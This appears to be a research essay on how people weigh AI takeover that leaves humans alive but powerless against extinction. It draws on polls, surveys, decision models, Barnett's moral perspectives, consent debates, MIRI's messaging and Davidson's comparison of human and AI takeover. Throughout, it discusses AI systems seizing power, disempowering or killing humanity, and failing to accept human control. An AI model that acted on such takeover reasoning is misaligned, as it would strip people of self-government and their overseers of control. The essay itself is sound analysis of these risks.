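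The word "doom" suggests death, so someone could reserve it for extinction and still consider a takeover nearly as bad. Welfare also rose rapidly in both of the poll's bloodless takeovers, and respondents might have answered differently if people had been poor as well as powerless.

Another difficulty is that the poll's order treats a bloodless takeover as milder than a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of people and leaves humans in charge. Someone who takes the impartial long-term view could easily think the takeover worse, but couldn't mark it as doom without appearing to call the catastrophe doom too. The author did invite people who disagreed with the order to explain why in the comments.

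One critic there objected that most of the outcomes in the middle of the line would never last, because powerless people who were in the way would end up dead. The author replied that the question was about what counts as doom, not what is likely. But respondents may find it hard to separate the two. A person who expects AI rule to end in extermination within a decade will probably call it doom, even if life would be good until then.

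### Extinction and near-extinction

Much larger studies have measured how bad people think extinction is. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about peace and the two wars on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable.

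Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked these people which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent of people dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans chose the second, which the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

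Other participants read altered versions of the three outcomes. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad in each version. The last column shows results for a small group who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
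| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken people's concern for the immediate victims. With fewer human deaths to think about, more participants gave priority to the species' survival, although the rise in the American sterility group narrowly missed statistical significance. Reminding participants only that humanity could have a long future after a catastrophe with survivors, and would have none after extinction, doubled the share in both countries.

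In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about it. If one short paragraph can change the answers of a quarter of British participants, a poll about AI rule could probably produce quite different results depending on whether it mentioned future generations.

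The utopian version had the largest effect. Participants read that survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version didn't mention. Schubert and colleagues attribute the extra effect to the quality of the future, but some of it may have come from this reminder.

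The basic result shows only that most people find near-extinction more than half as bad as extinction, though Schubert and colleagues write that people find it almost as bad. Suppose extinction has a badness of 100. Anyone who gives the loss of 80 per cent of people a badness above 50 will say that the step from no catastrophe to that loss is greater than the step from that loss to extinction. A participant who simply counted deaths would give it 80 and another might give it 51, but both would answer the question the same way.

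The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in another order, which was 17 per cent of the British participants in the basic version and 34 per cent of the Oxford students. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to struggle on. Their views would be especially relevant to a study of AI rule, where a main question is whether survival could be worse than death.

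The experiments give only indirect evidence about AI rule because the survivors in them never lose power. They can rebuild and run their own affairs, and in the utopian version they end up with a better world than ours. But the utopian description doesn't specify who governs. Kind AI systems could provide a world without war, crime or sadness, and nobody knows whether the 77 per cent would have valued that future as highly if they had been told AI systems governed it.

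Still, the results suggest what a direct study might find. People who focus on immediate victims would probably judge a takeover that spares everyone to be far better than one that kills everyone. Reminding them of the long term might narrow the gap, but only among those who think a future under AI rule would be much worse than one under human rule. It could widen the gap among those who mainly want humans to continue and be happy.

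Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample of 143 to 251 people each. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said extinction within the next century would be bad, 6 to 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The reasons for avoiding extinction that participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

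AI rule that spared everyone would avoid the pain of a mass killing, but the other two reasons, progress and protecting future generations, are harder to apply. People could keep everything humanity had achieved but stop making progress themselves. Future generations would exist, but someone who thinks protecting them includes handing on their freedom would say we had failed them. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask about survival without power, so their participants had no reason to say which part of progress or protection they cared about.

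### Two outcomes in one question

The most widely quoted figures on AI catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The surveys' best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it, giving a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

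Nobody can work out separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment from these answers. A researcher who gives extinction a 9 per cent chance and disempowerment 1 per cent gives the same answer as one who expects the reverse. The word "similarly" adds another problem, because respondents have to decide how bad disempowerment is before they can say how likely the combined outcome is. Suppose two researchers both give extinction a 3 per cent chance and comfortable life under AI rule a 10 per cent chance. If only one of them thinks comfortable powerlessness is as severe as extinction, that researcher will answer 13 per cent and the other 3 per cent, even though they disagree only about how bad such a life would be.

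AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2023 to divide 100 per cent among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On average, they gave the extremely bad outcomes 9 per cent. Subtracting this from 16.2 per cent wouldn't give the probability of disempowerment with survivors, because researchers who thought permanent disempowerment extremely bad would have included it in the 9 per cent.

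Small changes in wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked a different group how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Such disasters are a subset of those that AI advances could cause, so they can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10 per cent instead of 5, and the mean was 19.4 instead of 16.2. Mentioning loss of control may have brought to mind scenarios that people answering the broader question hadn't considered.

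The press usually leaves out the second half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a series of headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Researchers can make the same mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that definitions of doom vary, yet it reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4 per cent within 100 years. That figure comes from a version of AI Impacts' combined question.

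Some AI researchers have broader objections to the survey. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, telling Scientific American that the questions involve speculating about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. The combined question suits that purpose reasonably well, since anyone who answers with a high probability is worried about something very bad, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to work on preventing deaths or on keeping humans in control.

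AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026 and still combined the two outcomes. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisation collected the answers in December 2024 and analysed those of 1,580 respondents, from about 20,000 invitations. The median had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median that far. Because the survey combined the outcomes, it can't be used to tell whether any increase in concern was about dying or about losing control. The organisation thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruits from.

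Other surveys have adopted the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent from people about to attend an event at Harvard, a self-selected audience interested in the subject. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that it defined humanity's downfall as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 language models to the combined question and warns that they are probably echoing published expert polls.

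Asking only about deaths avoids the ambiguity but leaves out takeovers that kill nobody. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would count even if humans recovered and stayed in charge. Comparing these forecasts with AI Impacts' figures therefore still wouldn't isolate the chance that humans survive but are marginalised.

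### Surveys of the public

No representative public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask people to compare AI rule with extinction. Pollsters have mostly asked about danger in general or about policy. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory in which more than half of Americans were concerned about AI's "existential threats". Respondents could have taken that phrase to mean death, enslavement or something vaguer. NDTV also cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down. Respondents might have favoured this because they fear for their lives, jobs or freedom, or because they distrust technology companies.

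The Sentience Institute, which researches attitudes to animals and AI, has come closer with its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports one round from 2021 and two from 2023, with nationally representative samples totalling 3,500 American adults. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported one on sentient AI. These answers are strong evidence that many Americans don't want such systems to exist, and they make it unlikely that most would welcome AI successors. But someone can support both bans and still much prefer living under AI rule to dying.

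In one of the 2023 rounds, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 people how far they agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and, separately, that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Separate questions are an improvement on a combined one, but both statements are predictions, so the answers don't show which outcome people think would be worse.

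Pauketat and colleagues then averaged the two answers, along with a third about the importance of AI safety, into a single index of perceived risk. On a seven-point scale, someone who was certain that humans would lose control but saw no risk of extinction would answer 7 and 1, while someone with the opposite expectations would answer 1 and 7. If they gave the same answer about safety, their index scores would be identical. The published data could still distinguish them, since participants responded to each statement separately.

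One result is weak evidence that people care about human control for reasons other than safety. Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether AI systems should be subservient to humans. Support for this had no clear relationship with how dangerous people thought AI was, or with how much moral concern they felt for AI systems. The researchers suggest that some people may believe in a hierarchy with humans above machines. Such people might object to even the kindest AI ruler, but the researchers didn't ask how much respondents would give up to avoid one.

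Asking people to rate each outcome separately might not reveal how they compare the two. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction alone, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another American sample to rank eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People could likewise rate both AI rule and extinction as extremely bad, but strongly prefer preventing one of them when made to choose.

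## How the moral comparison changes what risk of takeover people accept

Two people can agree that human survival under AI rule is better than extinction and worse than human rule, yet disagree about whether to build advanced AI. For example, one may think survival under AI rule is nearly as good as human rule, while the other thinks it is barely better than extinction. To decide, they need to know how much better each outcome is than the next and how likely each one is.

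### From a ranking to a decision

Score extinction 0 and a good human-run future 1, and let *d* be the score for marginalised survival. The forum poll's median answers were a 15 per cent chance of mass death and a 15 per cent chance of disempowerment without it, which leaves 70 per cent for a good outcome. If mass death counts as extinction, the expected value of building advanced AI is

0.70 × 1 + 0.15 × *d* + 0.15 × 0 = 0.70 + 0.15*d*.

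Suppose not building the AI is worth 0.8. This is less than 1 because people would miss its benefits and still face other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

| View of marginalised survival | *d* | Value of building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as human rule | 0.9 | 0.835 | Build |
| No better than extinction | 0 | 0.70 | Don't build |
| Much worse than extinction | −0.5 | 0.625 | Don't build |

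Building is the better choice only if 0.70 + 0.15*d* is more than 0.8, which requires a *d* above about 0.67. If two people agree about every probability, but one thinks life under AI rule is worth three-quarters of a good human future and the other thinks it is worth half, only the first should build.

These figures are illustrative, since so few people answered the poll. Counting every mass death as extinction also makes building look worse than it would if survivors recovered from some of those catastrophes. The 0.8 is invented, and the results depend heavily on it.

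| Value of not building | *d* above which building is better |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 1 |

If not building is worth less than 0.70, building is better for everyone who thinks AI rule is at least as good as extinction. If not building is worth more than 0.85, building is worse even for someone who thinks AI rule is just as good as human rule. The moral comparison decides whether to build only between those values, a range of 0.15, which is the chance of disempowerment. The more likely people think they are to survive a takeover, the more often their view of such survival will decide whether they should build.

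A person's moral view also affects how much value they place on not building superintelligence. In Bostrom's simplest person-affecting model, people live about 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If a 1,400-year life scores 1, never building scores only about 0.03, so building is much better whatever *d* is. On the impartial long-term view, a delay of some decades matters very little compared with a future of a billion years. If waiting made success much more likely, it might score 0.95, and building now would be worse whatever *d* is. The comparison between AI rule and death therefore matters most to people who hold neither view in its pure form.

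### The limits people give

The poll also asked what chance of doom would make developing AGI unacceptable. The median answer was 1 per cent, though only a handful of people replied. Anyone who held that view and put the chance of mass death at 15 per cent would find developing AGI unacceptable whatever they thought of AI rule, because the risk of mass death alone would be fifteen times their limit.

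The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a similar figure. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that he would accept at most a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI. Aaronson calls a person's limit their "Faust parameter". He reasons that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. His limit applies to extinction, so a takeover that left everyone alive would not count against it.

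Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49 per cent. He doesn't give a limit, but he thinks the present risk is in double digits and far above what he would accept.

One respondent to the forum poll set the limit at 80 per cent. He expected most of the doom to be fairly mild disempowerment, in which AI systems would probably help people end poverty, factory farming and ageing. He also saw some value in AI systems settling the universe, and feared that a pause before AGI could become permanent and prevent anyone from doing so.

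The decision model shows how such a high limit could be reasonable. Suppose the chance of doom is 80 per cent, made up of 70 points of disempowerment and 10 of extinction, and that *d* is 0.8. Building is then worth

0.20 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.76.

If all 80 percentage points of risk were extinction, it would be worth only 0.20. Accepting up to an 80 per cent risk of mostly mild disempowerment is therefore far less reckless than accepting the same risk of everyone dying. The respondent also thought developers should pause once they had AGI and use the time to lower the risk, rather than rush to superintelligence.

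### Three moral perspectives on delay

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) works out what three moral perspectives imply for alignment research and for delaying advanced AI. A total utilitarian who takes the long-term view wants to fill the universe with happy beings. A "human species preservationist" wants above all for the human species to continue. A near-termist wants to improve the lives of people who exist now or soon will.

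| Perspective | Alignment research | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian, long-term | Unclear, plausibly neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the aim is alignment |
| Human species preservationist | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
| Near-termist | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three |

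The total utilitarian's verdicts follow from Barnett's view that AI successors might produce as much happiness as humans would. Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* is a standard source for the argument that safety is worth long delays. *The standard case for delaying AI* objects that this argument doesn't apply to a takeover by AI systems that then build an advanced civilisation. If so, extinction would no longer score 0 in the decision model, and for some utilitarians all the outcomes could score close to 1.

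The other two perspectives differ mainly over how much present people should give up for safety. Barnett says a species preservationist would accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A near-termist would refuse, because billions of people would die of old age during the delay, while the lower risk would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion now alive. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit people now alive if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

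His one-in-three threshold comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's income, and AI either makes everyone 20 times as rich or kills them. If each doubling of income adds the same benefit (logarithmic utility), becoming 20 times as rich adds ln 20, or about 3, which raises the value of a year of life from 6 to about 9. The gamble then breaks even at a risk of death of 3/9, or one in three.

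If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster, the added value might be 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. The break-even risk is then 0.95/6.95, or about 14 per cent, and even infinite wealth would barely raise it. Jones likewise finds that the acceptable risk in his models is much lower when wealth can improve life only up to a limit. The exception is when AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes, because longer lives are the same kind of benefit as the lives at risk. The near-termist case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

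Barnett finds the total utilitarian and near-termist perspectives the most convincing, which largely explains why he doesn't favour a pause. But self-government has no value in itself under any of his three perspectives. A species preservationist could be content with a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, and a near-termist with a comfortable life under supervision. Someone who cares about self-government could have good reason to delay AI even if nobody was at risk of dying.

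The table also doesn't specify whether comfortable life under AI rule counts as a "similarly bad" outcome. Suppose the chance of extinction is 15 per cent and the chance of comfortable life under AI rule is 25 per cent. A near-termist who counts only extinction is well below one in three and would oppose a delay, while one who counts both gets 40 per cent and might support it.

Barnett compares the risk from AI to the risk of driving, because most people accept a lifetime risk above 1 per cent of dying in a car. The comparison shows that people will risk death for convenience. But drivers mostly choose the risk for themselves, whereas a few AI companies are choosing the risk from AI for everyone.

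### The objection that nobody may impose the risk

A participant in the forum poll's discussion rejected the question about acceptable risk. He said it amounted to asking what percentage of the world's population one was willing to kill in expectation. He thought an answer implying a million deaths and one implying a billion were both monstrous, and that ending factory farming or achieving immortality wouldn't justify either. In his view, nobody was entitled to gamble with everyone's lives based on their own calculations.

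The poll's author replied that even a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction means about a million expected deaths, so the objection would rule out almost any risk. He asked about the billions who would die without AGI in the coming decades, and about the other threats to humanity that AGI might prevent. He also wondered whether the real objection was to someone acting alone and, if so, whether it would be acceptable for the United Nations to vote to create AGI with a 33 per cent chance of doom.

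The reply about lives saved is weaker than it looks, because it treats failing to save people as equivalent to killing them. A drug company is not allowed to test a dangerous medicine on people without their knowledge, even if it expects to save more lives than it takes. The point about tiny risks is stronger. Every power station and airline puts some bystanders at risk, and few people think they need permission from all of them. So the objection is hard to defend as a ban on imposing any risk without permission, but it is much more convincing as a demand that people get permission before imposing large risks on others.

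Häggström illustrates the demand for consent with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking by releasing a new model. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon would normally ask the patient, and Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Häggström also doubts that people would accept anything like the paper's odds. He suspects that most would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

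Medical consent gives each patient a veto, but giving every person on Earth a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people, which Häggström thinks goes too far. He asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public, and at the very least the support of a solid majority of the world's population. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a statement with a similar condition, whose tens of thousands of signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely.

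A majority vote would be far better than no vote, but it wouldn't remove the objection entirely. If 60 per cent of humanity agreed, more than three billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted, including children too young to understand it. Later generations couldn't vote either, which matters especially for marginalised survival, because people born under AI rule would have to live with their ancestors' choice.

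People can agree to a risk without agreeing to the result. A patient who accepts a 15 per cent risk of paralysis hasn't given the surgeon permission to paralyse her. Similarly, if people voted to build AI knowing it might seize power, and it did, that would still be a takeover.

### Tolerating, consenting, permitting and not resisting

People who say they could accept AI rule may mean only that they would find it tolerable, as someone might find life in a wheelchair tolerable without wanting to lose the use of her legs. The poll respondents who didn't call a bloodless takeover doom may have meant only that.

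Consenting to something means agreeing to it knowingly and freely, whereas permitting it means allowing it when one could prevent it, whether or not one likes it. A government that thought AI rule would be bad might still permit companies to risk it for fear of losing jobs or falling behind a rival. Barnett goes further than reluctant permission in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he is happy to bring AI systems with different values into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children.

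People can decide not to resist a takeover without consenting to it. The Danish government surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940 because it thought fighting was hopeless, but it had not agreed to be occupied. People who had lost control to AI systems might also decide not to fight them, but this wouldn't make the systems' rule legitimate.

The same value of *d* can support very different choices before and after a takeover. If people already under AI rule could fight for full control, with everyone dying if they lost, fighting would have the higher expected value only if the chance of winning was greater than *d*. With *d* at 0.9, they should give in unless they are at least 90 per cent sure of winning. But before the takeover, when they could still prevent it without a war, a 15 per cent chance of AI rule costs them

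0.15 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.015,

or 1.5 per cent of the value of a good human future. That could be worth a great deal of regulation and research. So someone can reasonably plan to live peacefully under AI rule if it comes and still work hard to prevent it.

### Whether the difference should change what anyone does

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that, on typical views, people should probably act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people in expectation, and whether the chance of extinction is 10 or 90 per cent. Humans would lose power either way, and the future would probably be much worse.

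Whether he is right depends on *d*. If a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, its expected value is 0.1*d*, and if the chance is 10 per cent, it is 0.9*d*. The table shows how much preventing one takeover would be worth in each case.

| | 10% chance of extinction | 90% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| *d* = 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Preventing a takeover is almost as valuable under one forecast as the other to someone who thinks AI rule is nearly as bad as death, but almost five times as valuable under the second forecast to someone who thinks AI rule is nearly as good as human rule. Greenblatt's conclusion is therefore sound for people who mainly care about humanity losing the long-term future, but not for people who mainly care about staying alive.

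Some measures also make sense only because deaths and loss of control are different. Greenblatt notes that measures that don't stop AI systems from eventually taking over could still prevent deaths in earlier failed attempts. Better defences against engineered pandemics are a plausible example. Someone deciding how much to spend on them would need to know whether people were likely to survive the eventual takeover.

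In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov is more concerned with how blurring extinction and disempowerment affects an argument. He describes two ways people switch between a bold claim and a safer one. Someone who fears extinction may, when challenged, retreat to the claim that AI poses an existential risk, which includes disempowerment. But not everyone thinks disempowerment is bad or avoidable, so the safer claim may not support the original alarm. A successionist may want superintelligence for its own sake but talk about abundance and stability. Replying that extinction would be terrible misses the point, because the successionist considers it unlikely and was never mainly arguing about it.

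Nesov therefore thinks it useful for campaigns against AI killing everyone to stay focused on extinction. Listeners can then tell what they are being asked to believe and decide separately how much they care about losing control.

Wording can also influence what people expect. "Humanity survives, without power" and "humanity is doomed to permanent powerlessness" describe the same future. Someone who badly wants humans to survive may become too confident in that future when it is described the first way, because it lets humans survive without AI systems sharing much. One proposed remedy is to assume temporarily that permanent disempowerment is impossible, leaving only extinction and a good future. Anyone who expects humans to survive must then explain why AI systems would share real power with them.

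Greenblatt and Nesov disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt asks how the death toll affects someone who already considers a takeover a disaster. Nesov's warning applies most to conversations with people who don't consider it one. These people may change their minds about the whole problem once they learn they would probably live.

### Saying that everyone dies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the threat of everyone dying central to its campaign. Under its 2024 communications strategy, it aims to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned systems smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children". It also says that other organisations water down the message and that audiences have grown numb to ordinary political talk.

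A critic argued in an online discussion that MIRI's leaders don't seem firmly committed to the literal claim that misaligned AI will kill everyone. He thought they had said little about the strongest reasons to expect survival, which are that an AI might care slightly about humans and that trade might give it a reason to spare them. He accepted that anyone who put the chance of universal death above 75 per cent could honestly say that misaligned AI "will" kill everyone. But he thought that, for most people, a 50 per cent chance of billions of deaths would be just as strong a reason to stop a takeover as the certain death of everyone. He therefore saw little to gain from the more extreme claim and wanted MIRI to replace it with one that was easier to defend.

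A member of MIRI replied that he wouldn't use such confident language if he thought humans had even a 10 per cent chance of surviving in a zoo or on an asteroid, and that he considered this far less likely. On reflection, he thought losing the long-term future mattered more than the deaths. But the thought of his family and friends all dying soon horrified him, and he saw nothing wrong with emphasising a prediction he believed. He did think campaigners could slip into misleading people on this subject. He said that if MIRI came to expect humans to survive but lose the future, it should change its message, even if the new one was less punchy.

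That defends the speaker's honesty well, but it is a weaker defence of the slogan as a way to persuade. If a listener hears only that everyone will die and then meets a good argument that some people would live, she may conclude that the danger has passed. Commenting on the strategy, Barnett put the chance of doom this century below 20 per cent, and he thought several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent. He was much more reluctant to shut AI down because he expected it to be very good for people now alive. Better evidence that AI would kill people might persuade someone with his priorities, but hearing that humans would lose control of distant galaxies probably would not.

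Campaigners can make the case without claiming that death is certain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting the race to superintelligence even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 per cent. The wording "everyone could die, and anyone who survived could lose control for good" is less memorable than MIRI's, but it would be true under a much wider range of forecasts.

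### AI rule or a human dictator

Restricting AI could help human rulers seize too much power. The proposal for an international agreement says the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but fewer than the present course. Advanced AI could also let a few people take over a country or the world. Some people are more willing to accept AI rule because they expect a human dictator to be worse.

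Davidson (2025) leans towards that view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and that people still gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson finds current systems kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

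An AI that seizes power would be atypical, as dictators are among people, since a takeover would show that at least part of its training had failed. Davidson distinguishes training an AI to accept human control from training it to have good values, and thinks the first could fail while the second largely succeeded. A person who seizes power is likely to be unusually ruthless or self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

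An invented example shows how much depends on his distinction. Suppose 90 per cent of AI systems have good values, and that 5 per cent of those would seize power if they could, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. Of the systems that seized power,

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 47 per cent

would have good values. Suppose also that 60 per cent of people have good values, and that 0.1 per cent of those would seize power, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Only 7 per cent of human dictators would then have good values, so AI rule looks much better. But if only 0.5 per cent of the well-intentioned AI systems would seize power, the figure for AI rulers falls to about 8 per cent, and the advantage almost disappears. The better good values protect against power-seeking, the worse the news when an AI seizes power anyway.

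Davidson gives other reasons for doubt. People know roughly what humans want, such as friendship, love and pleasure, while an AI's values might be far stranger. Companies may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and much less on kindness. Such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects them to create a good deal of value. A dictator who already had everything might also become less cruel, since there would be no more need to hurt people to get ahead.

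In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader said that he and others had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. He also thought people were reading the title as a stronger claim than it is.

The comparison looks different to someone who mainly wants to survive. Human dictators have killed millions, but they have usually kept most of their subjects alive, and a dictator would rarely want humanity to end. Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill half of everyone, which is worse than the record of almost any tyrant. But that record may be a poor guide to a dictator who no longer needed subjects because machines did all the work. Nearly everyone would lose self-government under either an AI or a human dictator.

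Fear of dictatorship can make people accept more risk from AI by lowering the value of not building it. Suppose that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance of a lasting dictatorship worth 0.2. The value of not building then falls from 0.8 to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If AI rule is no worse than extinction, building is worth at least 0.70, so it now seems the better choice even for someone who thinks AI rule has no value.

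However, that calculation assumes that building AI carries no risk of dictatorship, while Davidson worries that AI could help a small group take over. If a fifth of the futures in which humans keep control of AI also end in dictatorship, those futures are worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.59, instead of 0.70. Building is then better only if *d* is above about 0.61, close to the original 0.67. Fear of a human dictator is a strong reason to accept more risk of AI takeover only if building advanced AI makes such a dictator less likely.
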